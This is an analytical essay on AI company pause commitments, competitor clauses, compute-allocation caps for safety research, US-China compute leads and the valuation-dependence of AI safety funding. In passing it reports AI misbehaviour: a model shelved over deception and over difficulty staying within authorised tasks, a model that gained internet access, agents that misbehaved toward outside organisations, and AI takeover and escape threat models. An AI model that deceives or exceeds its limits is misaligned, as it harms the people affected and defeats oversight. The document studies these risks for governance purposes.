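|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
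| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals press on with weak safeguards and are close behind or ahead | No delay |

The last row, which is the target scenario, is not in the appendix because it covers whatever the other three rows do not. Anthropic still has some obligations there. If it believes that industry-wide AI risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals would create risk anyway, it must explain this in a published risk report and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. This involves more people in the decision, but they may approve going ahead. The board can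 also change the policy itself after consulting the Trust.

Later versions express more willingness to pause but add no obligation to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

The new wording mattered within nine months. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had reached the danger level for AI research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the level, though it was uncertain.

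If the expected model is close, Anthropic meets the first half of the condition in the table's first row. It very likely doesn't meet the second half, because several rivals are only months away. The second row requires strong evidence about the safety of every such rival, which is hard to get when outsiders see only part of what each company does. So although the company has announced that it is at the level its policy treats as most serious, it probably has no obligation to delay anything.

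The February version recommends that all developers at this level show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised to do ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development, have AI systems search those records for signs of trouble, and produce alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. It also said it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

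### The competitor clauses compared

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protection (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). According to *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not substantially raise the overall risk of serious harm.

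Google DeepMind had included a similar clause in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This clause is broader than OpenAI's because a rival could trigger it by not adopting such measures, even without releasing anything dangerous.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's differ mainly when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until a rival has released something, and the company has to announce the exception. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once the company has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. That duty would never begin in a fast, secretive race, while OpenAI's promise would continue by default.

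OpenAI's test of overall risk is still weaker than it looks. Once one company has released a dangerous system, each later company can argue that its own release adds little risk. Each might be right, even as the total risk keeps growing.

A promise that depends on every rival keeping strong safeguards also becomes less likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has an 80% chance of keeping strong safeguards in a crisis. If they decide independently, there is only a 41% chance that all four do so. If the company can obtain strong evidence of this in half of those cases, its promise applies about 20% of the time.

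### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI was the first to face such a decision in public. According to Fortune (2026), its framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached "Critical", the highest danger level. On 7 August the company concluded that its model Astra might be at that level for hacking. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

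This was fairly close to the target scenario, because the main rival didn't stop. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence, without waiting for proof.

But OpenAI kept only part of its promise. Some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter security rules. By 11 September, five weeks after the finding, GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also begun to rewrite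 the framework now that its models were approaching the danger levels in it. Better knowledge of the models is a good reason to revise a framework, but revision is also most tempting when models approach those levels, and Anthropic had revised its own policy at a similar point.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the pause covered running the newest models with tools but did not affect ChatGPT or the service for outside developers. OpenAI also decided to replace the interrupted training run with a new one that included more alignment work. Abandoning a run wastes the compute already used on it, so OpenAI probably lost more than the 11 days suggest.

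OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for an improved model. Withholding a trained model is a real sacrifice, but the decision also served OpenAI's business, because customers would have disliked a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. It is therefore weak evidence that the company would withhold a model that customers liked and only safety researchers worried about.

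Anthropic chose a longer delay on 30 November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and nothing in the company's policy appears to have required it.

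| Decision | Length | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Sales and some other research |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | About two to six weeks until a replacement | The release of one model | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
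| Anthropic, November | At least six weeks | The first stage of training for the next model | Sales of existing models |

These delays are easier to judge as shares of a lead than as shares of a year. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay is about half of its lead. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or a little over a quarter of such a lead. Staff could probably make up some of that time by preparing experiments while training was stopped.

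The money at stake seems to have been modest. In September OpenAI had more demand for Astra than it could serve, so postponing the next model lost it few sales. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Share prices move for many reasons on any one day, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. OpenAI maintains that pausing weakened its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

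A pause that outlasts a company's lead would harm the company in a different way from a short one. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and its safeguards need six months of work. For the first three months it loses some profit and safety margin but stays ahead. In the fourth month a rival has the better model, and customers and researchers start to leave. No company came close to that point in 2026. The pauses show that companies will stop for weeks, but they are poor evidence of whether a company would stay paused for months after losing its lead.

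Anthropic's plans are also a clue to how much competition reduces what a company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 16% to 23% of the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

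### What state laws add

Three American states now regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

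SB 53 makes part of a promise legally binding, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own published framework. New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. In the earlier example, it would raise the cost of breaking the promise from $1 billion to $1.001 billion. If each week of pausing costs the company $200 million, the fine would keep it paused for about 50 minutes longer. Adding another five weeks would take a fine of $1 billion, or 2% of revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of about that size, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, but for breaches of the Act, not for breaking a voluntary promise to pause.

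State fines may not apply to the promises that matter most. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond them. If a company makes its promise to pause only in a voluntary document, a regulator may have no grounds to fine it for not pausing. California also lets a company change its legal framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

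The laws probably do more through the information they produce than through their fines. Incident reports and audits make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, so breaking one does more damage to its reputation, and that damage is much greater than the fine. The laws also apply to all large developers in the market, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its rivals by complying. But the three laws mainly require disclosure, and they don't set a common danger level at which everyone has to stop. The Illinois audits will begin more than a year after Anthropic announced that it had reached its danger level for AI research.

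### Whether pausing alone would help

The case against the weakened promises is that companies weakened them under the conditions they were written for. When Anthropic made its promise in 2023, it already had competitors, and pausing was always going to mean losing some of its lead. It withdrew the promise when it faced that loss. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees less point than usual in studying the new policy's exact wording because the policy is so flexible, though he expects it to have some influence on what the company does.

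The revision could also make other companies less willing to stop. If OpenAI had been willing to stop because it trusted Anthropic to do the same, it now had a reason to reconsider. Governments may also have put off legislation because companies seemed to have committed themselves. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic still raised $81 billion that month in the largest initial public offering on record, so weakening the promise did not cost it much money.

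Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. It repeated the warning in June, when it called for a plan to slow or pause AI development if systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). OpenAI now makes a similar argument for shared rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that depends entirely on what the company believes.

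The defence is right in some cases and wrong in others, depending on how likely a pause is to lose the lead and how careless the next company is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company stays in front with unfinished safeguards, 4% if it finishes them and stays in front, and 15% if a less careful rival takes over. Let q be the chance that a pause long enough to finish the safeguards loses the lead. Then

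*risk with a pause = 4% × (1 − q) + 15% × q*

This is below 10% as long as q is less than about 55%, so pausing is the better choice even if the company has roughly an even chance of losing the lead. If the rival would bring a 30% risk, pausing is better only if q is below 23%. A company that thinks badly of its rivals will therefore find reasons not to pause, and each company has an interest in thinking badly of the others.

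Losing the lead may also matter less than companies think. Amodei's main argument for being at the front is that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, but he concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can also do this to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that spreading them does not justify racing to superintelligence.

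The formula assumes that only the leading model matters, which isn't true of every danger. If each of four companies has a model with an independent 3% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 11.5%. If one company stops, the total falls to about 8.7%, even if the other three continue. Pausing while rivals continue helps much less against misuse, since an attacker can switch to a rival's model. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for misalignment in its own systems.

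A promise of a short, unconditional pause might be worth as much as a promise of a longer one that depends on rivals. If a company promises to pause for 26 weeks but the conditions are met only 20% of the time, it pauses for about five weeks on average. A promise to pause for six weeks whatever rivals do would yield slightly more if the company kept it 90% of the time, and Anthropic has now shown that it can bear a delay of that length. Outsiders could also check it easily, since they would only need to know whether training had stopped. But this comparison favours the short promise only if each extra week helps. If the safeguards need six months of work, the company could lose half of its lead in a six-week pause and still have an unsafe model.

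## Moving compute from capability research to safety

*Pacing* means deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems of a given capability. A company that pauses alone can gain a few weeks for safety research, which may need a year or more. The leading developers would have to slow down together to allow that much time, so that none fell behind by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asked companies to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

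Pacing is meant for a scenario in which researchers could make very capable systems safe, but not before competition forces someone to build them. It could give researchers more calendar time and free compute for safety work. Both benefits depend on companies being able to trust that their rivals have slowed down too.

### Accounting for the chips

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs verified accounts of how companies use their compute. For example, a rule might forbid a company to use its newest model for AI research during the model's first few months. To enforce it, auditors would have to check that none of the company's own research jobs ran the model, that nobody was using the version sold to customers for the same research, and that the company had no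 undisclosed chips.

Dean and Larsen propose a system of accounts with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. The record shows who started the job, which chips it used and for how long, which model and data were involved, and whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent started the job, the record points to that agent.
2. The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else, and estimates how much compute was idle.
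3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample could work well against large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the "other" category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. At 3%, the chance would be about 60%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

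Dean and Larsen think the basic system would not be robust enough once companies had a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% for capability research might be using 21%, or two fifths more. They worry most about research on other companies' chips and about misclassified projects, both of which can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They would first put the reports into the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries more liability.

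Companies would have to build much of this accounting from scratch. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". But the accounts would be useful even before anyone agreed to a limit, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on evidence about its rivals, and verified reports would supply some of that evidence.

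### What a cap would buy

Once the accounts exist, Dean and Larsen would limit the share of compute that goes to capability research. In their example, a company reduces it to about 20%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
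| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers receive 32 of the 46 percentage points of compute that the cap frees. Safety and other non-capability research gets 7 points, which nearly triples its share but still leaves it with about a ninth of all compute. The plan helps safety mainly by slowing capability research. It might also hurt companies less than it seems to, because they could sell the extra compute to customers.

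Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build ever better successors) by a year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or a shutdown. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in its details.

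A fixed percentage also limits capability research less as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a capability team whose share is cut from 64% to 15% will be back to its original amount of compute in about a year. It would still have much less than without the cap, but a government that wanted to hold research at its early 2027 level would have to keep lowering the percentage.

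Lifland thinks capping all capability research is better than delaying only the large training runs. Delaying only the runs would let researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the unused improvements would pile up. Capabilities could then jump when the runs resumed, and a foreign government could steal the improvements in the meantime.

No American company has to do any of this yet. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have auditors check their controls. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set a share of compute for safety. The chips already exist, so of the four components of size, this hedge mainly lacks authority.

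### Gan's model of who should pay

Extra compute for safety can come from capability research, but it can also come from customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two with a model of a single AI company during a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months, and each unit has one of three uses:

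*capability research + safety research + customers = 100%*

At full speed, the shares of compute are 50%, 5% and 45%. The pace of capability progress scales with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that share cuts the pace to 71% of full speed. The company then finishes only about four months later, because its growing stock of chips makes up for part of the cut.

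Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. With 5% of the compute, each month of work lowers it by about 8%. If F is the capability reached so far, Ḟ is the pace at which it grows and S is the stock of safety knowledge, then

*danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)*

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which adds up with each month of use. The second, k, is the danger of each step up in capability, however slowly the company takes it. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slower capability research allows more time to build safety knowledge before each new level, but it also lengthens the exposure at each level.

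A regulator chooses the shares to make H as small as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The company may reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake it.

Customers are worse off whichever source the compute for safety comes from. If it comes from their own share, they lose services immediately. If it comes from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need at the end of the period. The delay in getting that compute matters a lot if customers could use it at once, but very little if the chips are unsuitable for serving them.

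Gan finds that the compute for additional safety research should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff period, and partly from capability research if they could use less. Moving a unit of compute out of capability research removes 25% more danger than moving it away from customers, because it also provides extra time. But when customers could use all the freed compute, the harm from the delay outweighs this advantage.

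The break-even point applies to a company that gives half of its compute to capability research. If the share is above 64%, taking a little compute from research causes so little delay that research is a better source than customers, however much compute customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work. This conclusion is likely but not certain to be right, because the 73% also includes free users and other internal work. OpenAI's research share was only about half in 2025, by one estimate that Gan cites.

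### From 75% to 51%

With the baseline limits, it matters a good deal when the company does its safety research. The table shows the best rules that leave capability research at 50% and take all the compute for safety from the customers' share.

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
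| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14%. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improves the twelve-stage results by less than one percentage point at this budget, but it helps considerably more with three times the budget.

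These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that much more careful development would lower the risk to 40%. Gan interprets that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research in the model accordingly. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works quite well, and calculates how best to use it. Gan describes the results as conditional on this scenario, not as estimates of the real probability.

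The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because of a successful handoff, in which AI systems that are still under control help align their successors. In a variant where the danger continues afterwards, a constant share within the same budget leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. A slowdown could therefore work as intended during takeoff and still fail if the company handed over to systems it wrongly trusted.

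### Fixing a share before the science is clear

Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so Gan tests constant shares of compute against 13 versions of how it might work. In some of them safety research is less productive, in some its results stop applying to stronger models, and in some it also advances capability. A regulator who doesn't know which version is true has to choose shares that stay within the limits in all of them.

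In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen shares leave the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant shares picked by someone who knew the truth. The difference is small because, whatever the research achieves, the regulator already knows what each division of compute would cost customers and how much delay it would cause. The ranking of the divisions it can accept also hardly depends on what the research achieves.

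In the other three versions, if safety work also makes models more capable, the company moves faster than the regulator planned and customers lose less. The regulator could have set a larger safety share within its budget but doesn't know it. When the budget is at its baseline and customers can use all the freed compute, this ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. In the model, learning whether safety work makes models more capable would be worth more than learning whether it is unusually unproductive.

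Auditors therefore need a workable boundary between safety and capability research, which is hard to draw for methods such as training with human feedback. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their compulsory safety work, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because its rivals could copy the work.

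### If safety research has a threshold

All 13 versions share one assumption that matters greatly for the size of a hedge. Gan's formula for how fast researchers learn, compared with full speed, is

*learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)*

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something from the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Any increase in the safety share therefore helps at least a little.

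If compute beyond the first 5% achieved nothing until the share reached 20%, perhaps because useful experiments need a very large model, a constant share of 14.8% would leave the probability of catastrophe at 75%, although customers would give up just as much. The two-stage rule would still lower it to 52%, because its first stage is above the 20% threshold, where Gan's formula would apply as before. The two-stage rule's advantage over the constant share would be 23 percentage points, compared with less than 6 in Gan's results.

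With a threshold of 30%, the two-stage rule would fail as well. A regulator who knew about the threshold could still respond with a larger but shorter burst, but one who didn't would probably find out too late, because most of the money is spent in the early stage.

Another kind of threshold is a minimum total amount of safety research. At the full-speed share, the company does 18 months of safety research before the takeoff period ends. The constant 14.8% share raises this to the equivalent of about 24 months at the full-speed share, and the two-stage rule raises it to about 26. If alignment needed 30 months' worth and anything less gave no protection, both rules would fail. Keeping the 14.8% share and extending the period by a year would provide about 41 months' worth, but customers would lose much more.

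Delay does well here because half of the learning continues without any dedicated compute. But the comparison still supports Dean and Larsen's emphasis on time. If safety research needs a fixed amount of work to succeed, tripling its share for 18 months might add less than waiting another year. Even the extra year would be useless if the required total were far more than 41 months, as people who expect alignment to be extremely hard would believe.

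### Other sizes on offer

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project had made a stricter proposal, that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. As an alternative, companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended perhaps nine months earlier. The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and it requires assessors who can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

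In November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next one. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff. A 60-day wait after every new AI system delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers in the model kept using the previous system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his proposal would add perhaps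 a third of a year.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. He assumes six more generations of models, so waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

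In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the blogger ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time they reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index combines many tests into a single score, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of the cost of building a plant. ptd says 25% is obviously not enough, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

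The late deadline seems a bigger weakness than the 25% share. ptd makes the simplifying assumption that danger doubles with every five points. Danger would then double about seven times between GPT-6 Astra and the deadline, and only once more before 210 points, where the AI Futures Project expects systems that outperform top experts. By that stage in Gan's model, the best rules have already cut safety back to its minimum, because little danger is left to prevent. The same 25% would do much more good if companies started now.

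| Proposal | Capability research | Safety research | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No cap | No minimum | 37 days |
| Amodei's wait, at 60 days | No cap | No minimum | 126 days |
| ptd's share, by 205 ECI | No cap | 25% | None given |
| Dean and Larsen's 15% cap | At most 15% | About 11% in their 20% example | About a year |
| Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares | At most 5% | At least 25% | None given |

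### Whether slowing would give China the lead

The main objection to all of these is that American companies would slow down and Chinese companies would not. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage is more important than the US lead of a few months in research.

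A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable models, since extra chips speed up research less than proportionally. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with part of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else, so it could run far more models of equal quality.

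Parrack adds that racing causes setbacks too. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, but it would take many of them to add up to the year's delay that a 15% cap is supposed to cause.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail: China pools its compute while American companies stay separate, export controls on chips stop working, or the United States accidentally loses its lead. The table gives a rough idea of the first two. It assumes that an American company with a nine-month lead cuts capability research to 15% of its compute while a Chinese rival keeps it at 64%, and that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute.

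| Situation | American compute per company, relative to the rival | American pace, relative to the rival | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's advantage | 3.5 times | 91% | About 8 years |
| China pools its compute | 2.25 times | 73% | About 33 months |
| Export controls fail and Chinese compute triples | 1.2 times | 52% | About 19 months |
| Both | 0.75 times | 42% | About 15 months |

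The second and fourth rows assume that four American companies share the country's compute equally. In every row, the lead outlasts a one-year slowdown, which supports Parrack's view that the United States can pace for a while without losing its lead. In the last two rows, the lead would not outlast the two years that Amodei mentioned as a possible gain. A government could respond by raising the cap or pooling American compute, but it would need to notice the change in China within months.

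The calculation leaves out theft. If Chinese spies copied the newest American model, the nine-month American lead would disappear immediately, however much compute each country had. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as this is possible. A slower pace gives companies time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues argue that it also gives Chinese companies that copy American models or train on their outputs weaker models to learn from. Both benefits depend on companies spending the time on security, which a cap on capability research doesn't require.

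## Outside safety funding that depends on AI company valuations

Independent researchers, evaluators, policy groups and public institutes are a hedge against companies neglecting security during a slowdown, or their safety work failing or losing its budget. If that happened, these groups would have to find dangerous behaviour that a company had missed or kept quiet about, develop safeguards it no longer paid for, and persuade governments to act.

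A small version of this happened after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study what its agents had done. Redwood runs on grants, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one grant was worth $36 million. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. If so, a fall in their share prices could cut funding for much of this hedge at once.

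### Who pays in 2026

Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

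Most of Coefficient's $7 billion has come from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expect about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A *New York Times* article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) said the investment was expected to be worth billions. The couple's exposure to AI shares is therefore large, but there is no public figure for what fraction of their wealth it represents.

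The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer and much more exposed to an AI company's valuation. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those holdings. IT之家 reports that the foundation has approved $1 billion of commitments in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million. This money is for all its work, and "AI Resilience" is only one of the three initial programmes it lists.

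Anthropic's shares could pay for even more. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not said when the fund will start giving.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, and the company would add about $53 billion to match. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the November stock market listing.
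- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

Such totals can change quickly, as the value of the founders' pledge shows. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion at the public offering price.

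| Source | Amount | Dependence on AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 | Partial, through its main donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion committed in eight months, for all its programmes | Almost complete |
| Anthropic's fund, employee pledges and match | About $144 billion in shares, for any cause | Complete |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | None directly |

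Some of this money may not go to AI safety. Anthropic's employees may prefer to donate to other causes, such as malaria nets, and nobody has announced how much of the Public Benefit Fund will go to AI safety. Some of the money is also not fully independent of the AI companies. Anthropic owns its fund, and a group investigating OpenAI with an OpenAI Foundation grant would depend on the organisation that controls the company. Either source could pay for useful research, but neither seems a good choice as the only funder of a company's critics.

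### If AI shares crash

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), a co-founder of the grant platform Manifund, asks other people in the field several questions, including how exposed safety funding is to a crash. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person answered that the chance was "not that low", and that Claude had estimated 10% but they would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety, are heavily exposed to AI.

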